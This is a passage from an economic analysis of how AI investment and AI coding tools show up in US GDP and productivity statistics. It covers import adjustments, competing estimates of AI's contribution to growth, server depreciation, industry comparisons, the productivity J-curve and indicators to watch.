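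BEA calculates GDP by adding up final purchases and correcting for trade:

$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$

where $C$ is consumer spending, $I$ investment, $G$ government purchases, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. Imports have to come off because the other terms include goods made abroad. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of servers and $70 of that goes on imports. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30, which is the part made in the United States. The $70 of imports doesn't reduce GDP. It cancels $70 of foreign production that the investment figure had included.

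Growth depends on the change in spending, so buying the same servers again the next year adds nothing to it:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in servers | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Imports of servers | $70 | $70 | $0 |
| Part of GDP | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| Change from the year before | +$30 | none | –$30 |

Even the $30 may not be a net gain. If the people who built the domestic part would otherwise have built a $30 warehouse, GDP would have been the same without the servers.

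### What the software line contains

Most estimates of AI's part in growth also include software investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts this at roughly three times investment in computer hardware in 2025. Software investment grew at an annual rate of 9.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026).

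The software line includes ordinary software purchases and in-house work as well as AI products. Much of its recent growth would probably have happened without AI, since it grew about as fast on average from 2007 to 2023.

Recorded software investment, which many economists treat as a sign of the AI boom, is also a poor measure of AI's effect on coding. A successful coding tool can reduce it, as in the ten-developer example.

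### The Federal Reserve calculation

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, start with investment in software, data-centre buildings, power facilities, and computers and peripherals. They then subtract net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. For each category, the contribution to growth in a quarter is

$C_t = s_{t-1}\cdot 4g_t + s_t\left[(1+G_t)^4 - 1 - 4G_t\right]$

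where $s$ is the category's share of nominal GDP, $g$ its real growth during the quarter, and $G$ the real growth of GDP. The 4 turns quarterly growth into an annual rate. The second term is a correction for compounding and hardly matters. A category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter contributes 0.2 percentage points.

The import adjustment is harder, because some imported computers are laptops for households. Those enter GDP as consumption, so their imports shouldn't come off investment. The trade figures don't separate the two uses, so Soto and colleagues scale down the import share by

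$w = \dfrac{CG}{CG + CS}$

where $CG$ is imports of all capital goods except vehicles and $CS$ is imports of consumer goods except food and vehicles. They scale exports in the same way. If $w$ is 60%, an import surge that would have subtracted 0.4 points subtracts 0.24 points instead.

This weight probably removes too little. It reflects the mix of all imported goods, while much of the recent growth in computer imports has been in servers, which households don't buy. The calculation also leaves out imports of semiconductors and cooling systems. Computer hardware is only about half of AI-related imports, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed that Axios cites in *AI's hidden boost* (2026).

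The newsletter also gives the quarterly results:

| | Before imports | Net imports | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | –0.61 | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | –0.45 | 0.73 points |

Imports cancelled about four-fifths of the contribution in one quarter and under two-fifths in the next. Timing is one likely reason. A server that arrives in December and goes into use in February counts as an import in the fourth quarter and as equipment investment in the first quarter of the next year. Until then it counts as inventory, which the calculation leaves out. An average over several quarters is therefore more informative than any single quarter.

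These are annual rates, so 0.73 points for one quarter makes GDP only about 0.18% larger. They also use data from July, when the estimate of first-quarter growth was 2.1%. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) has since raised it to 2.5%.

### Why the estimates differ

Several other economists have made similar calculations. Rubinton and Patro's *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026), for the St. Louis Fed, uses four categories, including research and development, which Wells (2026) lists in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*. *Signal Briefing* (2026) gives their result as 0.97 percentage points before subtracting imports, compared with 0.81 points for similar categories in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. Knightley (2026) makes the calculation for the bank ING in *How much is AI contributing to US economic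 growth?*, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) covers the latest quarter.

| Estimate | Investment counted | Imports subtracted | Period | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinton and Patro | Information processing equipment, software, R&D, data centres | None | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Information processing equipment, software | Tech goods | Same three quarters, one by one | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
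| Soto and colleagues | Computers, software, data centres, power | Computers and parts, scaled down | Following two quarters | 0.14 and 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Computers, software, data centres | Computers and semiconductors | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 36% of growth |
| Econbrowser | Computers, software | Computers and semiconductors | Third quarter of 2026 | Close to zero |

Estimates of AI investment's share of GDP growth depend most on whether they subtract imports. Wells repeats a widely quoted claim that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, but that figure ignores imports. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, which subtract them, imply a share of about 28% for the same six months. Such shares are also unstable when growth is weak. GDP shrank in the first quarter of 2025, so AI's share of growth in that quarter is meaningless.

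The choice of categories matters less. Knightley's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 is 50% of annual growth when it counts all information processing equipment, which includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers and software lowers the estimate to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers it further to 36%. Knightley treats nearly all of the growth in these categories as AI spending, so even ING's final figure, a third of growth, looks a bit high.

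The import adjustment can also be too large. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of the income from that design work if companies don't record it properly as exports.

They also add up the value added of technology industries, which gives 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. More than half of the second figure comes from computer systems design, which includes firms that write custom software, so that part of the figure could include some real gains from AI coding along with everything else those firms do.

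Estimates from November 2026 of how much AI investment adds to US GDP growth still range from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The low estimate is from Goldman Sachs, which attributes most of the shortfall to imported hardware, as 方 (2026) reports in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*. The high estimate is from the investment firm Apollo and appears in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Apollo's estimate is closer to Soto and colleagues' figure before subtracting imports than to their figure after.

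### The economy without the build-out

None of these sums show what would have happened if companies had not built the data centres. Furman estimates this with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. He counts only spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This excess reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and he assumes 75% of it went on imports. In the simulation, the build-out raised GDP by about 0.3%.

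That is the total effect since mid-2024, not an addition to each year's growth. For a rough comparison, the five quarterly contributions reported by Carpinelli and colleagues and Soto and colleagues add up to about 0.5% of GDP. Their figures include ordinary growth in software and don't account for any other spending the build-out displaced.

Furman argues that data-centre spending could displace a good deal of other activity, because the Federal Reserve judged the economy to be already at full employment. In those conditions, extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages housing and other construction. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Data-centre spending can't explain the whole fall, since Knightley links the decline in some factory construction to the end of a government programme for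 chip makers.

The boom in AI shares may add as much to GDP as data-centre spending, because richer households spend more. Including it in the simulation doubles the effect on GDP to 0.6%. This extra demand is not evidence about developers' productivity either, and it could reverse. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) argues that ending the build-out would be close to neutral for GDP in accounting terms, because imports would also fall, but that falling share prices would slow consumption.

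Furman expects data-centre spending to reach 1.6% of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. If it stays there, its effect in his simulation levels off at about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028. Any larger gain has to come from what the data centres produce, which the simulation excludes.

### Gross output, net output and worn-out servers

The data centres supply the computing that AI coding tools run on. Carpinelli and colleagues think selling computing services could soon add about as much to GDP as building the centres did. They estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the land and building, plus about $0.2 million a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies' list prices for renting a rack were $6.6 to $10.1 million a year, so a fully rented rack would pay for itself in around a year.

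Their forecast also assumes that a large share of AI services goes to final users, such as consumers who subscribe to ChatGPT. That assumption fits coding tools poorly because they are mostly intermediate inputs. Many of the chips are also used for tasks other than coding, or for training new models.

A further problem is that GDP is a gross measure, so it doesn't subtract the wear on equipment. Net domestic product does:

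$\text{NDP} = \text{GDP} - \text{depreciation}$

Suppose the $100 of servers last four years, losing $25 of value a year, and use $5 a year of staff time and electricity that would have been useful elsewhere. If they supply services worth $20 a year to final users, GDP is $15 a year higher and net output is $10 a year lower. The services have to be worth $30 a year just to break even, or $55 if the servers last only two years. (Investors also need a return on their money, so the full cost is somewhat higher.)

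Depreciation applies to the whole $100, even though buying the servers added only $30 to GDP. Goldman Sachs puts AI-related capital spending at about $600 billion a year, and Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that server racks account for two-thirds of the cost of a modern AI data centre. If companies bought $400 billion of servers a year and each lasted four years, depreciation on them would eventually reach $400 billion a year, or 1.3% of 2025 GDP. The companies would have to spend that much each year just to maintain their capacity.

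Nobody knows yet how long the current chips will stay useful. Better ones may make them obsolete quickly, and heat may wear them out, but owners can also move old chips to less demanding work. At list prices, rent on the cheapest rack could fall by about 80% and still cover running costs and depreciation if the rack stays useful for four years, or by about 63% if it lasts two. Discounts, idle time and overheads would narrow that margin. The rent also shows only what AI companies will pay for computing, and they may be paying in the hope of customers they don't have yet.

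In the ten-developer example, suppose $0.2 million of the $0.3 million AI bill covers wear on the provider's servers, which the provider replaces as they wear out. The replacements count as investment, so GDP rises by $0.9 million when the five freed developers find equally good work. Net output rises by $0.7 million, the earlier figure, which treated the whole AI bill as used up.

| What happens | Change in real GDP | Change in net output |
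|---|---|---|
| Freed five find equally good work | +$0.9m | +$0.7m |
| The same, but servers wear out twice as fast | +$0.9m | +$0.5m |
| Freed five stay idle | –$0.1m | –$0.3m |

In the second case, faster server wear costs the economy another $0.2 million a year, but GDP doesn't change because the extra replacement servers count as output. If the provider hasn't yet noticed how quickly its servers are losing value, its price won't reflect the loss either, and the company will still believe the AI costs $0.3 million.

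## Testing official productivity figures against a no-AI comparison

Data centres pay off for the wider economy only if they help people produce more per hour, and US workers are producing more. In nonfarm business, which leaves out farms and government, output per hour rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew by 2.6% and hours by 0.2%. To find AI's part in this, economists need a counterfactual:

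$\text{effect of AI} = g - g_0$

where $g$ is the growth that BLS measured and $g_0$ is what growth would have been without AI. Nobody can observe $g_0$, so everything depends on how one estimates it.

Even $g$ is uncertain. BLS first put the year's growth at 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, then raised it by 0.3 percentage points a few weeks later. Estimates based on GitHub releases imply that cheaper coding would add only 0.12 to 0.18 percentage points a year. That effect is smaller than an ordinary revision, so the headline figure alone can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

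### Which past to compare with

The simplest estimate of $g_0$ is the growth rate of some earlier period. The choice of period matters enormously:

| Assumed growth without AI | Annual rate | Left to explain, out of 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2012–2017 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| As from late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | 0.9 points |
| As from late 2019 to late 2022 (rough) | 1.9% | 0.5 points |
| As since 1947 | 2.2% | 0.2 points |
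| As since late 2019 | 2.3% | 0.1 points |

Recent productivity growth looks like a boom that needs explaining when compared with the weak 2010s, but almost normal when compared with the average since 1947. The bottom row is a poor no-AI baseline because growth since 2019 already includes any contribution from AI.

The rough figure for 2019 to 2022 combines two sources. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. Together with the newer BLS figures, that implies growth of about 1.9% a year in the three years before 2023 and 2.6% since, though these estimates could be off by a few tenths because BLS revised its data in between. By these estimates, growth picked up by 0.4 points before ChatGPT and another 0.7 points afterwards.

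The timing of the acceleration fits AI fairly well, but few companies reported using it. In the Census surveys that Highfill and Samuels use, only 4.4% did in 2023. If those companies produced 4.4% of output, each would have needed an extra 16 points of productivity growth to lift the average by 0.7 points. The required growth was actually lower, because large companies use AI more and because employees use it even when their employer hasn't adopted it, as Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. AI still seems unlikely to have caused most of the acceleration in 2023.

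Productivity growth also did not keep rising as the tools improved. According to CME Group, productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, so growth slowed in the year when coding agents began to spread. CME Group says government layoffs and a long federal shutdown held productivity back that year. If so, other events can easily outweigh an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

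### Rival explanations

Several other things changed around the time AI coding tools arrived. The effect of pandemic hiring is probably the easiest to confuse with that of the tools, because it affected the same firms. Suppose a software company needs 100 developers, hires 20 too many in 2021 and lays off the extra 20 in 2023. Its output per developer falls by a sixth and then rises by a fifth. An economist who looked only at the years after 2022 would see a 20% gain soon after ChatGPT's release, even though the layoffs caused all of it.

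Higher interest rates could raise or lower productivity. When borrowing became more expensive in 2022, firms had a reason to drop their least promising projects, which raises the average output of the remaining workers. They also had a reason to buy less equipment and software, which slows growth in capital per worker.

The 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development raised the cost of employing developers. If a firm responds by running its existing products with fewer developers, output per developer rises for a while. But the firm has also stopped building some future products, so the gain may not last.

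Productivity can also rise because people move to more productive industries. Suppose half of all hours go to an industry that produces $40 an hour and half to one that produces $80, for an average of $60. If two in every hundred hours move to the more productive industry, the average rises 1.3%, to $60.80. That is about half the growth BLS recorded for the past year, although neither industry has become more productive. AI can cause such moves too, for example when a bank hires fewer programmers and they go elsewhere, so AI may still be the cause when growth comes from a shift between industries.

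The effects of these causes are hard to separate because most of them began within about a year of one another. Some economists break growth down by type of capital to estimate how much came from software. Others compare industries that use a lot of AI with industries that don't, hoping that interest rates and other such factors affect both groups equally.

### Half of growth, or almost none

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) break growth down by type of capital in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They find that making and using software accounted for half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024, and they argue that AI is already visible in the official statistics.

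They add up the same two gains as the earlier estimate for coding, one from making software more productively (the production effect) and one from using more of it (the use effect):

$C = \omega\, g_{A} + \alpha\, g_{S/H}$

Here $C$ is software's contribution to growth, $\omega$ is the software industries' share of output, $g_A$ is their TFP growth, $\alpha$ is software capital's share of income, and $g_{S/H}$ is the growth of software capital per hour worked. From 2017 to 2024, the software industries made up 6.3% of nonfarm business output and their TFP grew by 5.6% a year, which gives a production effect of roughly 0.35 percentage points. Software capital earned about 6.9% of income and grew by nearly 10% a year, which gives a use effect of 0.67 points. Together, the two effects account for about 1.0 of the 2.0 points of annual growth.

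In this calculation, software includes research on software as well as finished programs. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that 45% of US business R&D in 2022 was research on software products or on software inside other products, such as robots. About half of the use effect comes from this research. The R&D figures also include part of the large sums companies spend on computing to train AI models, so the use effect can grow when AI companies train larger models, even if nobody else works faster.

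Software also supplied half of productivity growth from 2012 to 2017, when it contributed 0.4 points a year to growth of 0.8%, so its half share in the later period is limited evidence of an AI effect. Both figures have since more than doubled, to 1.0 point and 2.0%. The accounting doesn't show how much of the 0.6-point increase in software's contribution AI caused. If AI caused all of it, productivity would have grown by 1.4% a year without AI, but if the increase would have happened anyway, AI added nothing to growth.

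Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that further research is needed to show whether AI caused the acceleration. Their conclusion holds if one accepts all software as a stand-in for AI. In the abstract of the published version, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) make the firmer claim that AI is "already materially affecting" the official figures.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. But they expect large and persistent effects, and think most of the transition still lies ahead.

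| | Bontadini and colleagues | Carollo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | All software and software research | Mainly generative AI |
| When its effects could begin | 2017 | After ChatGPT, in late 2022 |
| Latest evidence | 2024 | Mostly June 2026 |
| Conclusion | Half of growth came from software, and AI is visible in it | Small effects so far; the pickup mostly came earlier |

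Much of the disagreement is therefore about dates and definitions. Bontadini and colleagues start in 2017 because researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But Copilot and ChatGPT came out in 2022, about five years into their seven-year period. Companies used other kinds of machine learning before then, for example to forecast demand, and these may well have raised productivity, but they didn't write code. The later date is the right one for AI-assisted software engineering, and most of the growth that Bontadini and colleagues measured happened too early to have come from it.

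The productivity figures could reflect an effect of AI coding only if software's contribution had jumped after 2022. Investment figures offer little support for that. Real software investment grew faster in 2022 than in 2025, so software capital was already growing quickly before AI coding tools could have had an effect.

A change in how BEA measures prices may also explain part of the acceleration. In its 2023 revision, BEA began adjusting the price of cloud infrastructure services for quality, starting with data for 2016. Bontadini and colleagues count cloud providers among the software industries, and a faster-falling price index raises those providers' measured output and TFP. The adjustment didn't change GDP, because cloud services are intermediate inputs. It covers all of the later period and only the end of the earlier one, so it probably exaggerates the acceleration in the production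 effect.

The choice of date also feeds into a forecast. Bontadini and colleagues note that TFP in software grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole before 2017 and 4.7 points faster afterwards. They attribute the difference, 2.6 points, to generative AI, round it to 2.5, and assume that AI will bring the same advantage to software, research, design and other knowledge work that makes up 15% of the economy. In the long run, the boost to annual productivity growth is then

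$0.15 \times 2.5 + \dfrac{0.15}{0.6} \times 2.5 = 1.0 \text{ point}$

with a labour share of 0.6. The left-hand term is the production effect. The other is the use effect, which is larger because higher productivity also leads firms to invest more. If only half of the 2.6 points came from AI, the boost would be about half a point. A dispute over what happened in 2017 therefore turns into a gap of half a point a year in forecasts for the long run.

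Comparing countries doesn't isolate AI's effect either. American and European firms can buy much the same tools, but in 2015–19 software already contributed 0.47 percentage points a year to US productivity growth and only about 0.2 points in ten EU countries. Any gap between the two today might therefore predate AI.

### Industries that use more AI

Highfill and Samuels, of BEA, compare industries within the United States. They use Census surveys to rank 19 sectors by the share of companies that reported using AI in 2022, and call the top quarter AI-intensive. These are information, real estate, professional and technical services, company management, and education. They then apply a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is

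$\text{effect} = (A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$

where $A$ is growth in the AI-intensive industries, $B$ is growth in the others, and 0 and 1 mean before and after AI became widespread. Anything that changes growth equally in both groups cancels out. Highfill and Samuels take 2022 and 2023 as the "after" years.

They find that TFP in AI-intensive industries grew by an extra 2.1 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6. Labour productivity grew by an extra 1.3 points, though that estimate is only weakly significant. Taken at face value, these are huge effects. The averages behind them, in per cent a year, suggest a different story:

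| | AI-intensive, before 2022 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, before 2022 | Others, 2022–23 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | –0.4 | +2.1 |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Growth of output prices | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 | –2.3 |

Labour productivity in AI-intensive industries grew at almost the same rate as before. Nearly all of the 1.3-point difference arose because growth stopped in the other industries. AI could still have caused the difference if AI-intensive industries would otherwise have slowed just as much. But 2022 and 2023 were years of high inflation and recovery from the pandemic, which may have hit restaurants and builders much harder than consultants. If so, the method wrongly attributes the resulting difference in growth to AI.

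The results also depend on how AI-intensive sectors are defined. When Highfill and Samuels rank sectors by their AI use in 2018 instead, the productivity effects have the same sign but are less than half as large, and neither is statistically significant. This ranking changes only one of the five AI-intensive sectors, replacing education with finance. A result that depends on which of those two sectors is included is weak evidence, and Highfill and Samuels call their findings preliminary.

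The saving on labour held up better. In both versions, AI-intensive industries relied less on extra labour for their growth than other industries did. In the main version, they also bought fewer inputs from other firms, while their output growth did not speed up relative to that of other industries. We would expect this pattern from a tool that saves resources. Whether the economy gains then depends on what the freed people and materials produce elsewhere, as it did with the ten developers. Employment of under-25s in AI-intensive industries rose relative to that of workers aged 25 to 44, which fits poorly with the evidence that firms with Copilot hired fewer juniors.

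### Slower price rises and a smaller share for labour

A companion paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), examines whether customers benefited. It finds that output prices in AI-intensive industries grew 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the comparison with other industries would predict. This result holds after the change of definition. But it has the same weakness, because prices in AI-intensive industries rose faster than they did before 2022, and their growth looks slow only next to the 5.6% inflation in other industries.

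The price result isn't independent evidence of a productivity gain. In the accounts that both papers use, an industry's price growth equals the cost-weighted growth of its input prices minus its TFP growth. The companion paper's input-price estimates add up to a reduction of less than 0.2 points, so nearly all of the 2.3-point reduction comes from the TFP result. If the accounts overstate TFP growth in these industries, they understate price growth by about the same amount.

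Changes in cost shares are more useful evidence. Relative to other industries, labour's share of costs in AI-intensive industries fell by 1.1 percentage points a year in 2022 and 2023, while capital's share rose by 0.8 points and materials' share by 0.5. This looks like both cost shifting and growth, although Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused it.

National figures have moved the same way since then. The labour share in nonfarm business was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7% over the year while output per hour rose by 2.4%, although part of that gap arises because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) deflates pay with consumer prices. At nonfinancial corporations, BLS reports that output per hour rose by 5.0% and profit per unit of output by 18.7%. Cost shifting alone would not produce such a rise in output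 per hour. But profits depend on many things besides AI, and these figures don't connect the change to software.

### More and less exposed sectors

The BEA papers stop in 2023, before AI agents were useful. Soto and colleagues offer a comparison that anyone can update each quarter. They sort industries into three groups by exposure to AI: information, finance, and professional and business services are high; manufacturing, trade, education and health are in the middle; and construction, utilities, transport and hospitality are low. For each group, they subtract growth in hours from growth in real value added.

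Productivity has grown faster in sectors highly exposed to AI, but it also did before generative AI. The trends in all three groups of sectors have been fairly steady, which suggests that measured gains on individual tasks haven't yet sped up productivity growth at the sector level. Soto and colleagues would regard a widening gap between more and less exposed sectors as early evidence of an effect from AI, though they caution that the exposed sectors might have pulled ahead without it.

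Productivity growth does seem to have risen more in one AI-exposed sector than in the whole economy. Output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's growth was six percentage points above its average since 2010 of 7.7%, while growth in the whole economy was only one point above its average of 1.2%.

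That is the most encouraging figure for AI coding in the official data, because the information sector includes software publishers. But the sector also includes broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, and the figure covers only one year. Data centres employ very few people, so a company that opens one and rents out the computers raises the sector's output per worker even if programmers work no faster than before. Separating the effect of faster coding from that of more servers would require the same figures for software publishers alone, along with the growth of their capital.

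Even if the whole speed-up is real, it has added little to national productivity growth so far because the sector is small. It employs 1.8% of workers. If it produces 5% of GDP, an extra six points of productivity growth there adds 0.3 points to the national figure.

Sector comparisons can also miss a real gain. If cheaper software helps hospitals and builders as much as it helps banks, the gap between the groups stays the same and the comparison shows no effect. This would be a serious flaw if the main effect of AI coding were better software for everyone. The comparison works best for gains that stay in the industries that use AI.

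Other evidence suggests that the gains are real in places but small overall. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs had found no economy-wide link as of March, but did find gains of around 30% in two uses. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains, which they attributed more to innovation and demand than to cost cutting, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived.

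### Could hidden investment be masking a gain?

One explanation for that difference is that the executives are too optimistic, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Another is that the gains are real but firms are spending them on something statisticians don't count. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed the second explanation in 2021 and called it the productivity J-curve.

A new technology often requires firms to retrain staff, reorganise work and rebuild their systems around it. This work is an investment because its benefits come later, but the national accounts mostly don't record it as one. While the work is under way, people put in as many hours as before but produce less measured output, so productivity seems to fall, and then measured output jumps when the work is done.

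A hypothetical economy produces 100 a year with constant hours worked. For three years, it puts 2 a year into reorganising work around AI, and each year's investment raises annual output by 0.6 from the next year on.

| Year | True output | Hidden investment | Measured output | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | | |
| 1 | 100.0 | 2 | 98.0 | 0.0% | –2.0% |
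| 2 | 100.6 | 2 | 98.6 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 101.2 | 2 | 99.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 101.8 | 0 | 101.8 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 101.8 | 0 | 101.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In year 1, productivity seems to collapse although nothing has gone wrong. In year 4, it seems to boom, and the boom exaggerates the gain by as much as the slump understated it. In years 2 and 3, the measured growth rate is correct. Roughly,

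$g_{\text{measured}} = g_{\text{true}} - \Delta h$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in hidden investment as a share of output. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing, so firms have to keep spending more each year to mask a steady gain.

By this rough measure, hidden investment would have to rise by 0.45% of GDP, or about $140 billion a year, to hide a gain of 0.15 points a year from AI coding for three years. That is more than half of what all US developers and testers earn. To hide half a point a year, the median forecast for AI as a whole, it would have to rise by about $460 billion. The larger sum may be easier to believe because it could include office workers' time in every industry. It is hard to see where so much hidden effort would come from in coding alone.

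In-house software poses a further problem because BEA counts a set share of each programmer's pay as software investment, whatever they did that week. If a bank's developers spend a month learning to work with agents, BEA still records a month of new software, so measured productivity doesn't dip. It also doesn't jump when the same developers later produce more, because BEA values the software at cost. The J-curve is therefore closer to a flat line, and the gain becomes visible only if the bank itself works better.

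Some economists expect a shallow curve for AI. Bontadini and colleagues cite Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's argument that AI can spread through the internet connections, computers and office programs that firms already have, whereas steam needed new railways. Baily, Byrne and colleagues are more cautious and note that integrating revolutionary technologies has historically taken a long time. Firms can install a coding assistant in minutes, but those that Chen and Stratton studied took longer to reorganise code review.

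### The computer precedent

Those who expect a delayed gain often point to computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Highfill and Samuels recount that economists took about another 13 years to agree that computers had made a large contribution. They concluded that making and buying information technology accounted for over a quarter of US growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s.

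Hidden investment is one possible reason for the delay. Another is that computers were still a small part of the economy in 1987, so even very fast progress in making them added little to overall productivity growth. Steam is the extreme case. Between 1760 and 1800, productivity in making steam engines grew by about 3% a year and the use of steam power grew by 4% a year. But their shares of the economy were 0.2% and 0.1%, so together they added only 0.01 percentage points to annual growth.

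That excuse is weaker for software, which Bontadini and colleagues put at 6.3% of nonfarm business. They compare its use effect of 0.67 points a year with Oliner and Sichel's figures of 0.09 points for 1974–90 and 0.27 for 1996–99. The two definitions of software are broadly comparable, because BEA designed its estimates of in-house software at the time to include software research. If AI made software production much more efficient, the gain could appear without the industry first growing.

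The statistics changed as well. BEA adopted a better way of combining quantities in 1996 and began counting software as investment in 1999, and BLS made more use of quality-adjusted prices for technology. Part of the missing productivity therefore appeared in the figures because statisticians changed how they measured it. The same could happen with AI, most likely through changes in how they measure software prices and treat AI subscriptions.

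The precedent of computers is less encouraging about benefits to the firms that use them. By the early 2000s, economists had found strong productivity gains from making computers and from investing in them, but only limited evidence that firms using them gained anything beyond the return on that investment. If AI coding follows the same path, the gains should first appear in software companies' own productivity and in the amount of software that other firms install, while total factor productivity at those other firms might never surge.

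### What would count against a delayed gain

Economists can use the J-curve to explain both weak productivity, as a sign of investment, and strong productivity, as a sign that the investment worked. So the theory can be tested only if its supporters say in advance what should happen and when.

If reorganisation is delaying the gains, firms that adopted first should recover first. If firms that have used coding agents for three or four years still finish no more software per dollar than similar firms that started last year, reorganisation is probably not the cause of the delay. Researchers could already begin this test with data such as Jellyfish's. Chen and Stratton's estimate for resolved issues rose between the two versions of their paper, as it would if gains were delayed, but this is only one borderline result.

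Time-use surveys offer a more direct test, and it doesn't require waiting for a national boom. Hidden investment is rising if workers spend a growing share of their week on training, testing and redesigning their jobs around AI. If that share levels off and output per hour doesn't pick up within a few years, there was no hidden gain.

The early evidence doesn't fit a J-curve very well. Highfill and Samuels estimate that TFP rose in AI-intensive industries as soon as AI spread, whereas a J-curve predicts an initial dip. National productivity is also growing slightly faster than its long-run average. There could still be a J-curve if growth would otherwise have been even higher, but showing that would require separate evidence.

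### Indicators to watch

Output per hour will take years to give a clear answer, so it makes sense to follow several measures. Even price measures can point in different directions. Haskel (2026) reports that the quality-adjusted price of AI services is falling by around 30% a year, while Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. These findings can both be true if software companies keep the savings instead of lowering their prices, or if the index counts higher prices for better software as inflation.

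In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking the share of national income that AI capital earns and how fast the price of using that capital changes. The two should be considered together because AI capital's contribution to growth is its income share times the growth in its use. If AI capital earned 1% of income and firms used 40% more of it each year, it would add about 0.4 points to annual growth. At a share of 0.1%, the same increase in use would add 0.04 points, which is too little to notice.

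The table treats the three outcomes as pure cases and assumes that under cost shifting the freed workers find jobs.

| Indicator | Genuine growth | Cost shifting | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, together with total output | Both grow faster for several years | No lasting change in either | Weak at first, then faster |
| Productivity gap between more and less exposed sectors | Widens because exposed sectors speed up | No lasting change | Little change, or narrower at first |
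| Finished software per dollar of pay and AI bills combined | Rises | Stays flat | Flat or lower at new adopters, higher at early ones |
| Quality-adjusted software prices | Fall relative to other prices, unless sellers keep the saving | Little change | Fall later |
| AI capital's share of income | Rises while total output speeds up | Rises while total output doesn't | Small, but growing |
| Labour share | Can move either way | Falls if the money goes to profits | Steady while firms pay staff to reorganise |
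| Where freed developers go | Into work that adds to total output | Into running and supplying AI | Few leave; many retrain |
| Time spent on training and redesigning work | Levels off as output rises | Small, or levels off with no gain | Keeps rising |
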